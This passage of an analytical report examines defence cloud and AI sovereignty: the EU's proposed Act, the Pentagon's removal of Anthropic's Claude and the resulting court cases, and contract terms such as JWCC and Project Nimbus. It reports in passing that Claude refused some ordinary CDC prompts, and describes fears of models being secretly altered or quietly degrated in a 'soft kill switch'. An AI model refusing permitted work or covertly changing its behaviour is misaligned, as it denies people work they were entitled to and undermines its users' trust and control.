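Within a year of the Act's entry into force, each member state would have to assess the risks of its public bodies' cloud use, including in defence and national security. The state would then assign level 2, 3 or 4 to each activity that helps to preserve public order, and the bodies concerned could buy only services at those levels. A defence ministry would not automatically have to use level 4. But the Commission would write the assessment method, which must explain how states use the highest level for their most critical activities, including defence. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the proposal as allowing the most sensitive defence work to fall into level 4.

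If the Commission considered a state's choice too low, it could set the level itself. Governments may well resist this, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary by Jarnecki, suggests that even a government free to choose might find it politically difficult to defend putting any national security workload below the top level.

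A ministry required to move to another service would have at most 12 months to do so. It could avoid the requirement in exceptional cases, if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions could matter a lot for AI, because a ministry that wanted an advanced American language model might argue that no approved service was comparable, although it would not be allowed to write the tender narrowly to produce that result.

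None of this is law yet. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the bill. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Several European groups support the bill, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that, a week before that listing, members of the Parliament were arguing that the bill should both increase European control and help European technology companies grow.

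Those two aims can conflict. According to the Centre for European Reform, the Commission justifies excluding foreign companies as protection against cut-offs and spying, not as a rule to buy European. It estimates that the Act would exclude non-EU providers from between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts. That could still affect many defence workloads, but the American companies would keep most of their public-sector business. Irion and Warso conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market to European alternatives.

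Earlier negotiations also give reason for doubt. Jarnecki recalls that the EU's planned cybersecurity certificate for cloud services stalled when demands for sovereignty conflicted with national interests. Governments do not always buy what they recommend. France promotes European alternatives, but its domestic intelligence agency extended its partnership with the American software company Palantir in December 2025.

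### What Austria and the Netherlands are building

According to FOTI, Austria is the only country to have begun a government-wide move away from proprietary cloud providers. Desmarais reports that Austria's defence ministry has apparently switched to the open-source programs Nextcloud, for storing and sharing files, and LibreOffice, an alternative to Microsoft Office. The armed forces reportedly removed Microsoft Office from 16,000 workstations in 2025. Anyone may run and change open-source software, so if the original supplier withdraws, the ministry can keep using it and pay someone else to maintain it.

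The Brussels Times describes Austria's defence cloud as fully sovereign, but Bacherle more cautiously called the country "as independent as it gets right now". The products Desmarais names are also office tools, which an army can use to write reports and share files but not to train a vehicle detector. Austria's experience provides useful evidence about replacing everyday software but little about replacing a hyperscaler's accelerators and AI services.

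The Dutch plan is closer to what a defence AI workload needs. According to Desmarais, parliamentary documents show that the Netherlands built its current defence cloud with an American hyperscaler's technology, though the American companies do not run it directly. The defence ministry has now partnered with the Dutch telecoms company KPN and the French group Thales to build a cloud without American providers. Thales's S3NS venture relies on Google's technology, so hiring a European contractor does not guarantee European technology. The ministry has to specify which underlying technology the contractor may use.

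Desmarais gives no cost for the Austrian or Dutch project and does not say how many accelerators the Dutch cloud would have. Without that information, nobody can judge whether the Dutch cloud could replace a hyperscaler for training as well as storage. Jarnecki writes that European cloud services have a reputation for being expensive, but European providers say their prices are competitive for comparable services. Protecting these companies from foreign competitors may also make them less competitive over time.

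The remaining plans will take years. In February 2026 the European Defence Agency, which helps EU states cooperate on military projects, presented plans for a military data-sharing platform free of American dependencies by 2030. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which Jarnecki says would require about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The Act would also let public bodies share their data centres with one another at cost. If a neighbour had spare computing power, a small country might then be able to use it instead of renting from a hyperscaler.

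### American parts in European-owned clouds

A cloud company with European owners may still use Nvidia chips, run American software and offer American AI models. Critics of the ownership argument say that switching to such a company moves the dependence to another part of the supply chain. American companies dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe, according to research for the European Parliament cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. FOTI similarly notes that American-built "sovereign" clouds still need updates from the United States.

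The Act deals with only part of this. Its levels cover software but not hardware, so a service full of American chips could reach level 4. Irion and Warso object that the two are closely connected and want the assessment to include critical hardware. Leaving out hardware makes the new level 4 easier to reach than the top level of the Commission's earlier framework, but it also means level 4 provides less assurance. A separate part of the Act would require buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give some credit for European technology, including hardware. The Commission suggests capping the total credit at 15 of 120 points.

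Supporters of European ownership reply that they do not need complete independence. Crider told critics that "the goal is not immediate or total replacement" but resilience, and ECFR agrees that the EU need not build a whole new technological ecosystem. An embargo on chips would stop a European provider from buying more, but those already installed would keep working. The ministry would then have time to find other suppliers or make do with less. By contrast, a provider that closes an account can stop a rented workload the same day.

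The reply works less well for models. The ministry could move its vehicle detector to a European-owned cloud because it holds the weights and needs only a few dozen accelerators to retrain it. Moving the analyst's question-answering tool would change little if the tool still sent every request to an American company's model. The ministry would have to replace that model with one whose weights it could keep, and accept any loss in quality.

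Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the claim that a change of owner removes the risk. European ownership can remove a foreign parent's direct power to stop the service, but the chips, and often the software and models, still come from abroad. A cut-off of those supplies would take effect more slowly, but a ministry could also slow a cut-off in other ways, for example by running American software on machines it controls. It would need to compare the delay each option provides with the capability lost.

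Jarnecki expects this trade-off to be one of the main disputes over the Act. Critics will argue that denying armed forces the most advanced cloud and AI services weakens the security the Act is meant to protect. Supporters can answer that a weaker system, or none, may be better than one the forces cannot trust. That answer is easier to accept in peacetime, when a ministry can wait for a replacement. In 2022, Ukraine had to use existing computing capacity, much of which belonged to American companies.

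## The case that control can be kept without owning the cloud

A ministry that needs a hyperscaler's machines could try to keep certain powers for itself. Proponents of this approach disagree about which powers matter. Some want the state to control how it uses AI models, so that it can replace any of them. Others care more about who administers the cloud and who leads the recovery when it fails. A third group thinks the US government has to limit its own power to cut off its allies or demand their data.

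### Treating each model as a replaceable part

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that armed forces buy commercial models but build the surrounding system themselves. They want the state to keep "decision sovereignty", which they define as control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model receives each task, when a model version changes, what the system refuses to do, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action. They don't think it is enough for a human operator to approve every strike, because the operator may still be choosing from options that a supplier's rules have shaped.

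Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can influence military decisions without meaning any harm. The table shows how they apply to the drone ministry's question-answering tool.

| Source of influence | Example | What the design offers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The model refuses questions about targets | The ministry sends the question to another model |
| Updates | A new version misses reports that the old one caught | The ministry fixes the version and can go back to an earlier one |
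| Withdrawal | The seller suspends access or raises the price | A replacement model, or a reduced service without one |
| Hidden workings | Nobody at the ministry can tell why an answer left something out | The ministry keeps its own logs |
| Habit | Staff stop asking for things the model does badly | The ministry writes its own rules, separately from the supplier's |

Wei and Shu's design has six layers. When an analyst asks where vehicles moved overnight, for example, an input layer labels the drone detections with their source, reliability and uncertainty. One or more commercial models then draft an answer in a standard format, so that the ministry's other software doesn't depend on one maker's format. A state-run layer decides which model gets the question and what happens if that model fails. They call this layer orchestration, but it differs from a cloud's orchestration software, which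 chooses between machines. A review layer checks the answer against the ministry's rules and refers doubtful or serious cases to a person. An authorisation layer stops anyone from acting on the answer until a designated officer approves it. The last layer records the model, version, prompt and human decisions so that the ministry can investigate mistakes.

Wei and Shu would judge such a system by whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. To pass that test, the ministry would need a second model, already tested and cleared for secret data, and the chips to run it. Otherwise it would need a way to work without the tool, such as having analysts read the detections on a map.

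The state-run layer can't change what happens inside a model. If a model refuses a question, the ministry can only ask a different one. The ministry can keep an old version of a remote model only if the seller agrees. If the layer itself runs on a hyperscaler's machines, a cut-off stops it along with every model it manages.

Wei and Shu report no working system or measurements. They outline a design called the Energetic Paradigm but withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so readers cannot check whether it works. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after the design. Wei and Shu leave it to future research to measure how well a system survives a change of supplier.

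### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The Pentagon went through such a change in 2026, when it removed the American company Anthropic's models from its systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and later had a special government version. They reached it through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses military intelligence.

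Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

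On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. But government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

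The Pentagon's case rests mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with a black box that a hostile company controlled. He also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in operational decisions. He said its leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation that the existing contract clearly allowed.

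Supporters of the designation also argued from principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

Anthropic says it recognised the Pentagon's right to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use its executive had questioned. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change supplier. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, it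 would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test before use.

The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. That risk is more plausible, because tests can miss behaviour that a supplier has deliberately hidden, but it applies to any supplier of a closed model. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, and said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

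The evidence also covers only Anthropic's own access. Other companies ran the platforms and machines, and they may have been able to switch Claude off even though Anthropic couldn't.

Limits inside a model can cause more immediate trouble than limits in a contract. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Wei and Shu's design would have let the agency send the prompts elsewhere while it waited, but only Anthropic could change the model.

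### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that the Pentagon designated it under two laws. One designation went before a federal district court in California, and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The California court suspended its designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. The court pointed out that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a deal. It nevertheless left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

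The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, giving more weight to the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the label, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

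Because the two rulings concern different laws, the California victory did not lift the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

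The Pentagon feared that a company outside its control could change or withdraw a system during a war, and it did not accept the company's assurances. Europeans make much the same argument about American providers, but their governments also have to consider that the supplier answers to a foreign state.

### How long the replacement took

In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that by 5 October the BBC had learned that the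 Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The whole process therefore took about seven months. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's findings, attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, although the dates suggest little more than one.

The Pentagon had many possible suppliers. By April, generals were calling small AI companies, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and four other American companies to put AI on its classified networks. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose weights are public, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said the change had no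 operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

Michael went further and told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Michael had pushed for the change and Palantir sells the system, so both had reasons to make it sound easy. But trade associations representing government contractors told the California court about disrupted work and terminated contracts, and said their members had to re-engineer products for the Pentagon. Nobody has published a comparison of the old and new systems' performance.

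The episode is still the best available evidence for Wei and Shu's main idea, because a large military replaced a model it had built into its intelligence systems. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and a military with a second model ready could presumably have moved faster.

But the Pentagon had advantages that another country might lack. It chose when to leave, and it could keep using Claude while it moved. If a supplier or a government had stopped the service overnight, the Pentagon would have faced a seven-month gap in service. The replacements also came from American companies. A European ministry could switch between those companies if one of them objected to its work, but switching would not help if Washington ordered all of them to stop. The ministry would then need a model whose weights it held, running on machines it controlled.

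The Pentagon also relied on a private company for Maven, the system that made switching between models easier. Wei and Shu want the state to own the layer that chooses between models, but Palantir owns Maven, and Sankar said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data systems. The Pentagon became less dependent on one model maker, but it would probably find Palantir harder to replace than Anthropic.

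### Keeping control of administration and recovery

A ministry that can switch models may still run all of them on one hyperscaler's machines. In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) therefore focus on the control plane. They accept that a state will rent machines and buy services abroad, but want it to keep authority over policy, administrators' access, encryption keys, data movement, logs, and recovery after a failure. They call this "management sovereignty" and say it must hold in a crisis as well as in normal times.

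They consider four threats: physical damage to data centres, foreign legal orders, the loss of a supplier, and advances that weaken today's encryption. In their view, to keep sovereignty over a service, a state must be able to make decisions about it, operate it, obtain evidence of what happened, and control the keys and certificates that establish trust. A ministry could store all its data in its own country and still lose sovereignty because it needed a foreign engineer to restart the system.

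Stark and Wilkie group the remedies into three kinds of assurance. Governance assurance means that the ministry decides in advance what it must control and who may give orders in an emergency. Operational assurance means rehearsing those orders and keeping proof that they work, such as recovery times and access records. Technical assurance covers the tools that enforce the rules, including encryption, limits on data exports and logs that reveal tampering.

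Under this arrangement, the provider's engineer would have to ask the drone ministry for access to repair a fault. The ministry would approve access for a limited time and record the whole session. It would hold its keys in secure hardware under local control and keep the main logs in the country. It would also have authorised an officer beforehand to move the workload abroad if the region failed. Emirati banks had no such advance permission before the March 2026 strikes.

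The ministry would have to apply the same discipline to smaller services around the cloud. An outside monitoring company may receive the ministry's logs, and an AI service may receive its prompts. If a foreign company runs the login system, it could lock out the ministry's administrators. Stark and Wilkie think these services are often a bigger weakness than the main cloud.

This approach needs trained staff and a provider that agrees to the access rules. It also needs a second site with suitable chips and a usable copy of the workload, because authority to move a workload is useless without that copy.

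Stark and Wilkie also expect the state to be able to run and recover a service without outside intervention, which is harder. The ministry can require its approval before the provider's engineers enter its systems, but in an ordinary public region the provider runs the software that enforces this rule. If a government ordered the provider to cut off service, the ministry would keep its keys, logs and emergency plan but lose the machines. An air-gapped cloud with local staff comes closer to meeting the standard, at least until it needs new parts or updates.

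Stark and Wilkie acknowledge that their approach makes systems more complex and more expensive to run. Approving each engineer's access can also delay repairs. They recommend the strictest controls only for the most sensitive or essential services. They describe the paper as a design and governance analysis, and they did not build or test a system. Both work at the University of Technology Sydney and the consultancy Accenture.

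### Limits that only Washington can set

Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that technical and contractual protections can slow down an American cut-off but not prevent it. The US government holds the power to order one, so only it can limit that power. Chavez has held senior policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, which would all benefit if foreign governments felt safer buying American services.

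Chavez would let Washington cut off an ally or trusted partner only for sanctions evasion, transfer of technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, theft of model weights, or similarly damaging actions. The government would normally have to give notice, name the law it was using and allow the partner to fix the problem, but it could move faster in narrowly defined emergencies. Before a full cut-off, it would have to try milder measures, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. AI systems that support essential public services would keep running even after a full cut-off.

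Chavez would add a rule for orders that restrict a whole model instead of a named customer, as a US export-control order did in June 2026. The government would have to justify the order's breadth and choose the narrowest form that dealt with the danger.

Chavez proposes that American criminal investigators seeking a foreign public body's data should normally approach that body, or go through its government, before they turn to its cloud provider. The public body would then know about the request and could challenge it. Secret intelligence collection cannot work this way, so Chavez wants Congress to write the existing privacy safeguards into law.

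Chavez's precedents show that Washington has accepted limits before. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was taking European data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. Allied governments then obtained limits on the programme and European oversight of each request. In 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it promised to build future satellites without the ability to do so. More recently, the Trump administration made what officials called an "ironclad" promise that the United Arab Emirates would keep its access to American chips as long as it met security conditions.

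None of these is quite the commitment a defence ministry would want. The SWIFT agreement covers access to data, not cut-offs. The chip promise is a political assurance to one favoured buyer and is not backed by law. The GPS decision is the most reassuring because the government agreed to remove the capability from new satellites, which a later president could not easily reverse. Removing the power to cut off a cloud service would be much harder, since any provider has to be able to close accounts. Europe kept building Galileo, its own navigation system, after the GPS decision.

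Chavez recognises that such promises are fragile. Sanctions and export-control powers come mostly from permanent laws, while a promise to use them sparingly may exist only in an executive order or a trade deal. A new president could withdraw the promise in a day and still have the powers. Chavez would first put the limits into deals under a US programme that promotes AI exports, along with commitments from the companies to let customers hold their own keys and move to another provider. Congress would later write the limits into law. Until then, Chavez hopes the political damage from breaking a public promise would restrain the government.

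The plan offers less to armed forces than to hospitals. Chavez wants to protect core public services, health care and critical infrastructure, but does not list defence. The plan also permits a cut-off for "prohibited military or intelligence use". A defence ministry could therefore still lose its service if Washington opposed how it was fighting.

Slowing a service could be dangerous for an army, even if it may be a mild step for an office. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a provider adds delays, quietly makes a model less accurate or replaces it with an older one. In Gupta's view, a delay of a fifth of a second could ruin a strike, and the provider could deny having done anything. Chavez's notice rule would help only if the government admitted responsibility. The ministry would have to take its own measurements of the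 service to notice a hidden change.

Someone would also have to enforce the limits against the US government. Gupta points out that a foreign military customer lacks the American court and injunction that Anthropic had. Chavez proposes a right to review, which Congress could extend to foreign governments. But even Anthropic, with constitutional rights and a favourable ruling in California, could not persuade the D.C. Circuit to suspend its designation during a war. Courts might well be just as reluctant to intervene for a foreign ministry that challenged a wartime cut-off.

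## What defence cloud contracts promise

A foreign defence ministry that cannot rely on American courts to stop a cut-off can still try to protect itself through its contract with the provider. The contract can specify where the provider keeps data, who may work on the systems and when the provider may suspend service. It can also require the provider to warn the ministry about foreign demands for its data and to help it leave the service. But most defence cloud contracts are at least partly secret. The terms of two are better known, because the Pentagon released the work statement for one under freedom of information law and journalists obtained leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents about the other.

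The American contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), through which the Pentagon buys commercial cloud services for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. It awarded the contract to four companies in December 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion, as Demarest reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (2022). The ceiling only limits what the Pentagon may order. By September 2026 it had ordered about $1 billion, with 55% going to AWS and 28% to Microsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). The successor contract has a much higher ceiling, and the Pentagon plans a companion contract for smaller suppliers in 2027.

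The Pentagon buys some AI separately. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. Some early reports, including one by DW, left out Oracle and listed only seven. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Officials did not disclose how much the agreements were worth or which models would run first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

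| Customer and contract | Date | Supplier | Value | Form of cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, JWCC | December 2022 | AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion | Commercial services at all classification levels, plus portable equipment |
| United States, JWCC successor for hyperscalers | Bids due October 2026 | No award reported | Up to $21.6 billion over 10 years | Infrastructure, platforms and software |
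| United States, AI on classified networks | May 2026 | SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Not public | AI on secret and top-secret networks |
| Britain, intelligence agencies | 2021 | AWS | Not public | Details not public |
| Britain, Ministry of Defence | September 2025 | Google | £400 million | Sovereign cloud |
| Germany, armed forces | May 2025 | Google | Not public | Air-gapped |
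| NATO, communications agency | November 2025 | Google | Exact sum not public | Air-gapped |
| Australia, top-secret cloud | July 2024 | AWS | At least A$2 billion over a decade | Dedicated data centres in Australia |
| Israel, Project Nimbus | 2021 | Google, AWS | $1.2 billion | Commercial cloud, with data centres in Israel |

The public announcements of the British, German, NATO and Australian purchases give little more than the supplier, the type of cloud and sometimes a price. The press revealed the British intelligence contract. The announcements do not show, for example, whether Google is allowed to suspend the German armed forces' service for a breach of its terms, although their cloud is air-gapped, so Google has no connection through which to do so directly.

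### Where the data has to be

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* requires each supplier to have at least three data centres that can work independently at each level of classification. At least two must be in US customs territory (the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico), at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. The department can audit the physical location of its data and of any service it uses.

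This protects the Pentagon better than a rule that only keeps data in the country, because an attack or power failure that disables one site is unlikely to reach another 400 miles away. The suppliers must also show every year that a second data centre can take over from one that fails, but they may do so with design documents instead of a physical exercise. AWS's design in the Gulf also allowed for failures, but it broke down when several sites were damaged at once.

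Israel's Project Nimbus stores data on servers in Israel, but most of the AI processing still took place abroad in late 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. A location clause can therefore cover the drone ministry's archive without covering the tool that answers its analysts' questions. The ministry would need a clause that names inference, training, backups and logs as well as storage, and a provider with suitable accelerators in the country.

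### Who may work on the systems

JWCC's work statement requires everyone working on the contract to be a US citizen, "or as prescribed" in a separate cybersecurity plan. Staff who run the secret cloud need a secret clearance, and those who run the top-secret cloud need a higher one. The Pentagon can ask a supplier to remove anyone whose actions conflict with the government's interests, even someone with a clearance.

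Such rules can fail when one person writes a command and another types it. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are below secret but include material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon's cloud security rules required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident.

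Microsoft's solution was the "digital escort", an American with a security clearance who supervised foreign engineers online. When a system needed maintenance, an engineer in China could take the job and join an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the work and sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft said its foreign staff therefore had no direct access to customers' data or systems.

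The escorts often could not judge what they were copying. One staffing company advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour, and required a secret clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. An escort told ProPublica that the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. The escort said the team trusted the engineers but "really can't tell" if their work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said an escort would not notice if a script with a harmless name did something harmful. He also thought such a script could do only limited damage.

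Microsoft could have hired Americans to do the work. Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's escort plan to officials, said the Pentagon had suggested this but that it would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Federal guidance on maintenance already said escorts should be technically qualified, so the problem was foreseeable.

ProPublica found no evidence that an engineer had used the arrangement to attack the government, though such an attack would be hard to detect. Microsoft pointed to other safeguards, including training and an internal review of requests. It also said it had told the government about the escorts, but senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known. According to ProPublica, the security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

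### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025, after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never have access. The Pentagon's September rules were less strict. They allow foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" if their escort is technically qualified in the system concerned, ProPublica reports. The provider must also log who the engineer and the escort were, which countries they came from and which commands they ran.

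In December Congress used the annual defence act to ban people from countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing Pentagon cloud systems. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) explains that the ban covers direct and indirect access, even when an American supervises, and that the act requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts. GovWin IQ describes the test as citizenship, while ProPublica describes it as where a person is based. The difference affects whether the ban covers a Chinese citizen working in Ireland or an Irish citizen working in Shanghai. Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) had proposed a broader ban on anyone who was not a citizen of the United States or an allied country.

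The ban on indirect access closes the gap that Microsoft used, and investigators can check the new logs. But an escort still has to understand a command in time to stop it. Microsoft would not say whether it would keep using escorts or which countries its replacement engineers would work from, according to ProPublica. Hegseth also ordered an investigation into possible harm to national security and an outside audit. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the progress of the investigation and audit. The act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and then annually for three years.

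A staffing clause that says "only cleared nationals may access the system" would have permitted Microsoft's arrangement, at least on Microsoft's reading. A European ministry would do better to require that cleared nationals write or competently review every command and update, and to ask for the logs. That costs more, and a small country may not have enough cleared engineers who know a hyperscaler's software.

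### Who may switch a service off

JWCC's work statement lets the Pentagon turn any cloud service on or off, for one group of users or for everyone. Suppliers must keep enough staff to run the service around the clock. They have eight hours to fix a critical vulnerability or make a change for national security when the Pentagon tells them to. Their portable equipment for units in the field, including its AI tools, must keep working without a connection. The work statement also cites the standard US terms for commercial purchases, which require a supplier to keep performing the contract while a dispute is being settled.

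The work statement also requires the supplier to keep control of the hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines. If another company owns the equipment, the supplier must have unrestricted physical access to it, and the owner must give the Pentagon at least 120 days' notice before ending their agreement. The Pentagon considers this control critical to its security because it wants one company that can act quickly on its orders.

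The arrangement suits the Pentagon because its suppliers are under American law. A European ministry that copied the clause into a contract with the same companies would be requiring an American company to keep control of the ministry's cloud. The ministry could still give the company orders under the contract, but the US government could give the company conflicting orders.

### Israel's terms in Project Nimbus

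Israel tried to solve this problem with contract terms. In 2021 it signed the Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon for an initial seven years. The contract lets government agencies, security services and military units move their data to the companies' clouds and use their AI services. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian described the contract, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of it, and on people familiar with the negotiations.

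According to that account, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they do, Israel can sue for breach of contract and the companies face heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order the companies to stop serving Israel, or that employees, shareholders or activists might persuade them to. One document describes the fear that the companies would decide a customer was "causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

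The contract also replaces the companies' usual rules on acceptable use. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A government memo noted with approval that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. Google has repeatedly said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both accounts can be literally true if a special policy applies, and The Intercept reported in 2024 that Google and Israel had agreed on an "adjusted" version of the policy.

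The companies won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they accepted these conditions. Microsoft worked for the Israeli military under separate, ordinary commercial terms, and in September 2025 it withdrew some services from an intelligence unit. Intelligence sources said the unit's data was to move to Amazon's cloud. But the Israeli army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the protections in Nimbus did not cover much of its computing.

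### The coded payments

Israel also wanted to be told if a foreign government obtained its data. Courts in the United States and elsewhere can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The Nimbus contract reportedly gets around such gag orders through small payments, termed "special compensation" in the contract, an arrangement reportedly known as the "winking mechanism".

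The company pays Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the country that received the data. It pays 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is +1, and 3,900 shekels for Italy, whose code is +39. If the company thinks the gag order bars it from identifying even the country, it pays 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. The payment is due within 24 hours of the data transfer.

Former American prosecutors and other lawyers told the Guardian that the payment could break a US order to keep a demand secret. Some thought it might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. That argument seems weak, since the payment's only purpose is to tell Israel what the court has forbidden the company to say.

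Both companies deny evading the law. Amazon said it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties to the United States or any other country. Israel's Finance Ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law, and declined to discuss the terms because they are confidential. In these statements, neither the companies nor the ministry denied that the contract contains the clause. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company said whether it had ever made such a payment.

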